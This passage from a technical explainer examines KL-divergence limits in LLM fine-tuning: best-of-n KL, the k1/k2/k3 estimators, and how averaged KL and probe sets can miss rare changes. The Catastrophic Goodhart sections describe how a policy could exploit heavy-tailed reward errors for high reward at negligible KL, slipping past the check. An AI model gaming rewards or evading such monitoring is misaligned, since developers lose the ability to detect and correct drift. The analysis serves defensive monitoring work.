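Developers can also limit how fast KL grows. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a trial run when KL rises by more than a set percentage for several steps in a row. This helps developers abandon unstable settings, but it doesn't limit total drift. With a threshold of 5%, KL could grow by 4% per step without ever triggering the rule, and 100 such steps would multiply it by about 50.

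### The KL of best-of-n

The usual formula for the KL of best-of-$n$ follows from ranking every possible answer from 0 to 1 by reward. If ties and repeated answers are negligible, the base model's rank $u$ is uniform. The best of $n$ samples has density $nu^{n-1}$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln(nu^{n-1})\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

At $n=16$ this is $2.773-0.938$, or about 1.84 nats, and at $n=1{,}000$ it is about 5.9 nats. The weights don't change, so the parameter distance is zero in every norm.

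*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound, not always the exact value. If a model has only two answers, each with probability one half, choosing the better one can at most double its probability. The KL therefore never exceeds $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats, while the formula gives 1.84 for $n=16$. The formula is accurate when $n$ is small enough that the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the samples.

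Even exact KL values from different methods aren't interchangeable. RL needed far more KL than best-of-$n$ to reach a similar reward, so a budget of 6 nats that is generous for best-of-$n$ could be tight for RL. Gao and colleagues also point out that some changes raise KL without affecting either reward, while a small, well-targeted change can substantially alter behavior within a low KL budget. A KL limit therefore has to be calibrated for the training method, the direction of the KL, and whether it is summed or averaged over tokens.

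### Estimating KL from samples

Three common estimators of reverse KL, known as k1, k2 and k3, average different functions of the ratio $r=\pi_0(y)/\pi(y)$. Here $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models assign to an answer $y$ sampled from the fine-tuned model.

Take the earlier three-token example, in which fine-tuning changes the probabilities from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.799, 0.2, 0.001). The true reverse KL is 0.101 nats:

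| Estimator | Quantity averaged | Expected estimate | Standard error with 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | $-\ln r$ | 0.101 | 0.016 |
| k2 | $\tfrac12(\ln r)^2$ | 0.018 | 0.034 |
| k3 | $r-1-\ln r$ | 0.101 | 0.30 |

The simple estimate described earlier is k1. k3 is also correct on average, and it is popular partly because it can never be negative. But 93% of k3's expected value here comes from the third token, which the fine-tuned model produces only once in a thousand samples. About 90% of batches of 100 samples don't contain that token, and in those batches k3 gives about 0.007 instead of 0.101.

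The same problem occurs in language models. Amini and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews. Both k1 and their exact next-token calculation gave a KL of 6.76, with standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.11 respectively. The k3 estimate was 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54. Very large ratios and numerical error affected k3 most on neutral and negative prompts, where fine-tuning had changed the model's usual response.

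Clipping extreme ratios makes a KL estimate steadier but, as *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) notes, also moves it further from the true KL. If the estimate is used to decide when to stop training, clipping may obscure the very changes a developer wants to find.

Training against a KL penalty requires the gradient of the KL as well as its value. *KDRL* (2025) explains that differentiating k3 gives a biased gradient, while differentiating k2 gives an unbiased one, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL's value. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) notes that k3's expected gradient is that of the KL with the two distributions swapped. In a small test with binary sequences, *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that k1 gave an unbiased gradient when the penalty was part of the reward, but not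 when it was part of the loss.

A developer can sensibly use one estimator for training and another for deciding when to stop. A rule that checks a noisy estimate after every step tends to stop training too early, because a single high reading is enough to trigger it. Requiring several readings above the limit makes early stops less common but lets the model drift a little farther.

### What an average hides

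A KL budget usually limits the mean KL over prompts. If the KL is 10 nats on one prompt in 10,000 and zero on the rest, the mean is only 0.001 nats. A cap of 0.1 nats would allow a hundred such prompts in every 10,000. Yet 10 nats is a large change. If the fine-tuned model always gives the same answer to one of these prompts, the original model would give that answer only about once in 22,000 attempts.

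The probe may not contain the affected prompt. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of including a one-in-10,000 case, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000 prompts.

The mean can also hide rare answers to a single prompt. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can be serious when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential.

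Suppose the chance that an answer's reward exceeds $t$ is $1/t^2$. A model can then raise its average reward by at least about 10 by giving an answer worth more than a million once in every 100,000 attempts. The original model gave such answers once in a trillion attempts. The KL is approximately

$$10^{-5}\left(\ln\frac{10^{-5}}{10^{-12}}-1\right)\approx0.00015\text{ nats}.$$

If the chance instead fell exponentially, as $e^{-t}$, the same strategy would cost about 10 nats.

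Kwa and colleagues prove that, with a heavy-tailed reward, some policy always achieves an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL. If only the reward errors are heavy-tailed, such a policy may provide no more true benefit than the original model. They also argue, using a simple model rather than a proof, that a fixed KL cap would probably lead to the same outcome, because once the reward is very large, making rare errors more extreme raises it more than improving ordinary answers does.

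The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. In tests of two open reward models, the rewards mostly looked light-tailed. The highest-scoring input found by a search was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality don't cause this failure, although Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent.

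Bounding the reward prevents the extreme version of the problem. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, a KL of 0.00015 nats can change the average reward by at most 0.009. A model can still exploit a bounded reward, but it needs a larger KL to gain much.

### Several probes, extreme values and direct tests

Setting a KL limit for each probe set can catch a change that a pooled average hides. Suppose 950 general prompts average 0.01 nats and 50 medical prompts average 1.5. The pooled mean is about 0.08, so training would continue under a pooled limit of 0.1 but stop if the same limit applied to the medical set. The sets could cover the new task, the old tasks, general text and prompts that previous fine-tuning runs affected badly.

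A developer can also cap a high quantile of the per-prompt KL, or its maximum. In the same example, the 99th percentile would fall among the medical prompts. But the 99.9th percentile can miss a change on one prompt in 10,000. The maximum would catch that change if the probe contained the prompt. When the estimates are noisy, though, the maximum may come from the prompt with the largest error. Rechecking the few highest prompts with more samples, or with the exact next-token calculation, would help separate real changes from noise.

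Direct behavioral tests measure the harm itself instead of the size of the change. They can count old questions that a model now answers wrongly, as Harmon and colleagues do, or harmful requests that it no longer refuses. But they cover only behavior someone thought to test. If a model fails none of 3,000 randomly chosen prompts, its failure rate is probably below 0.1%, but that still allows hundreds of failures in a million conversations.

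Using the tests to choose among many checkpoints also favors checkpoints that happened to do well on those prompts. The final check should therefore use prompts that were not used to choose when to stop.
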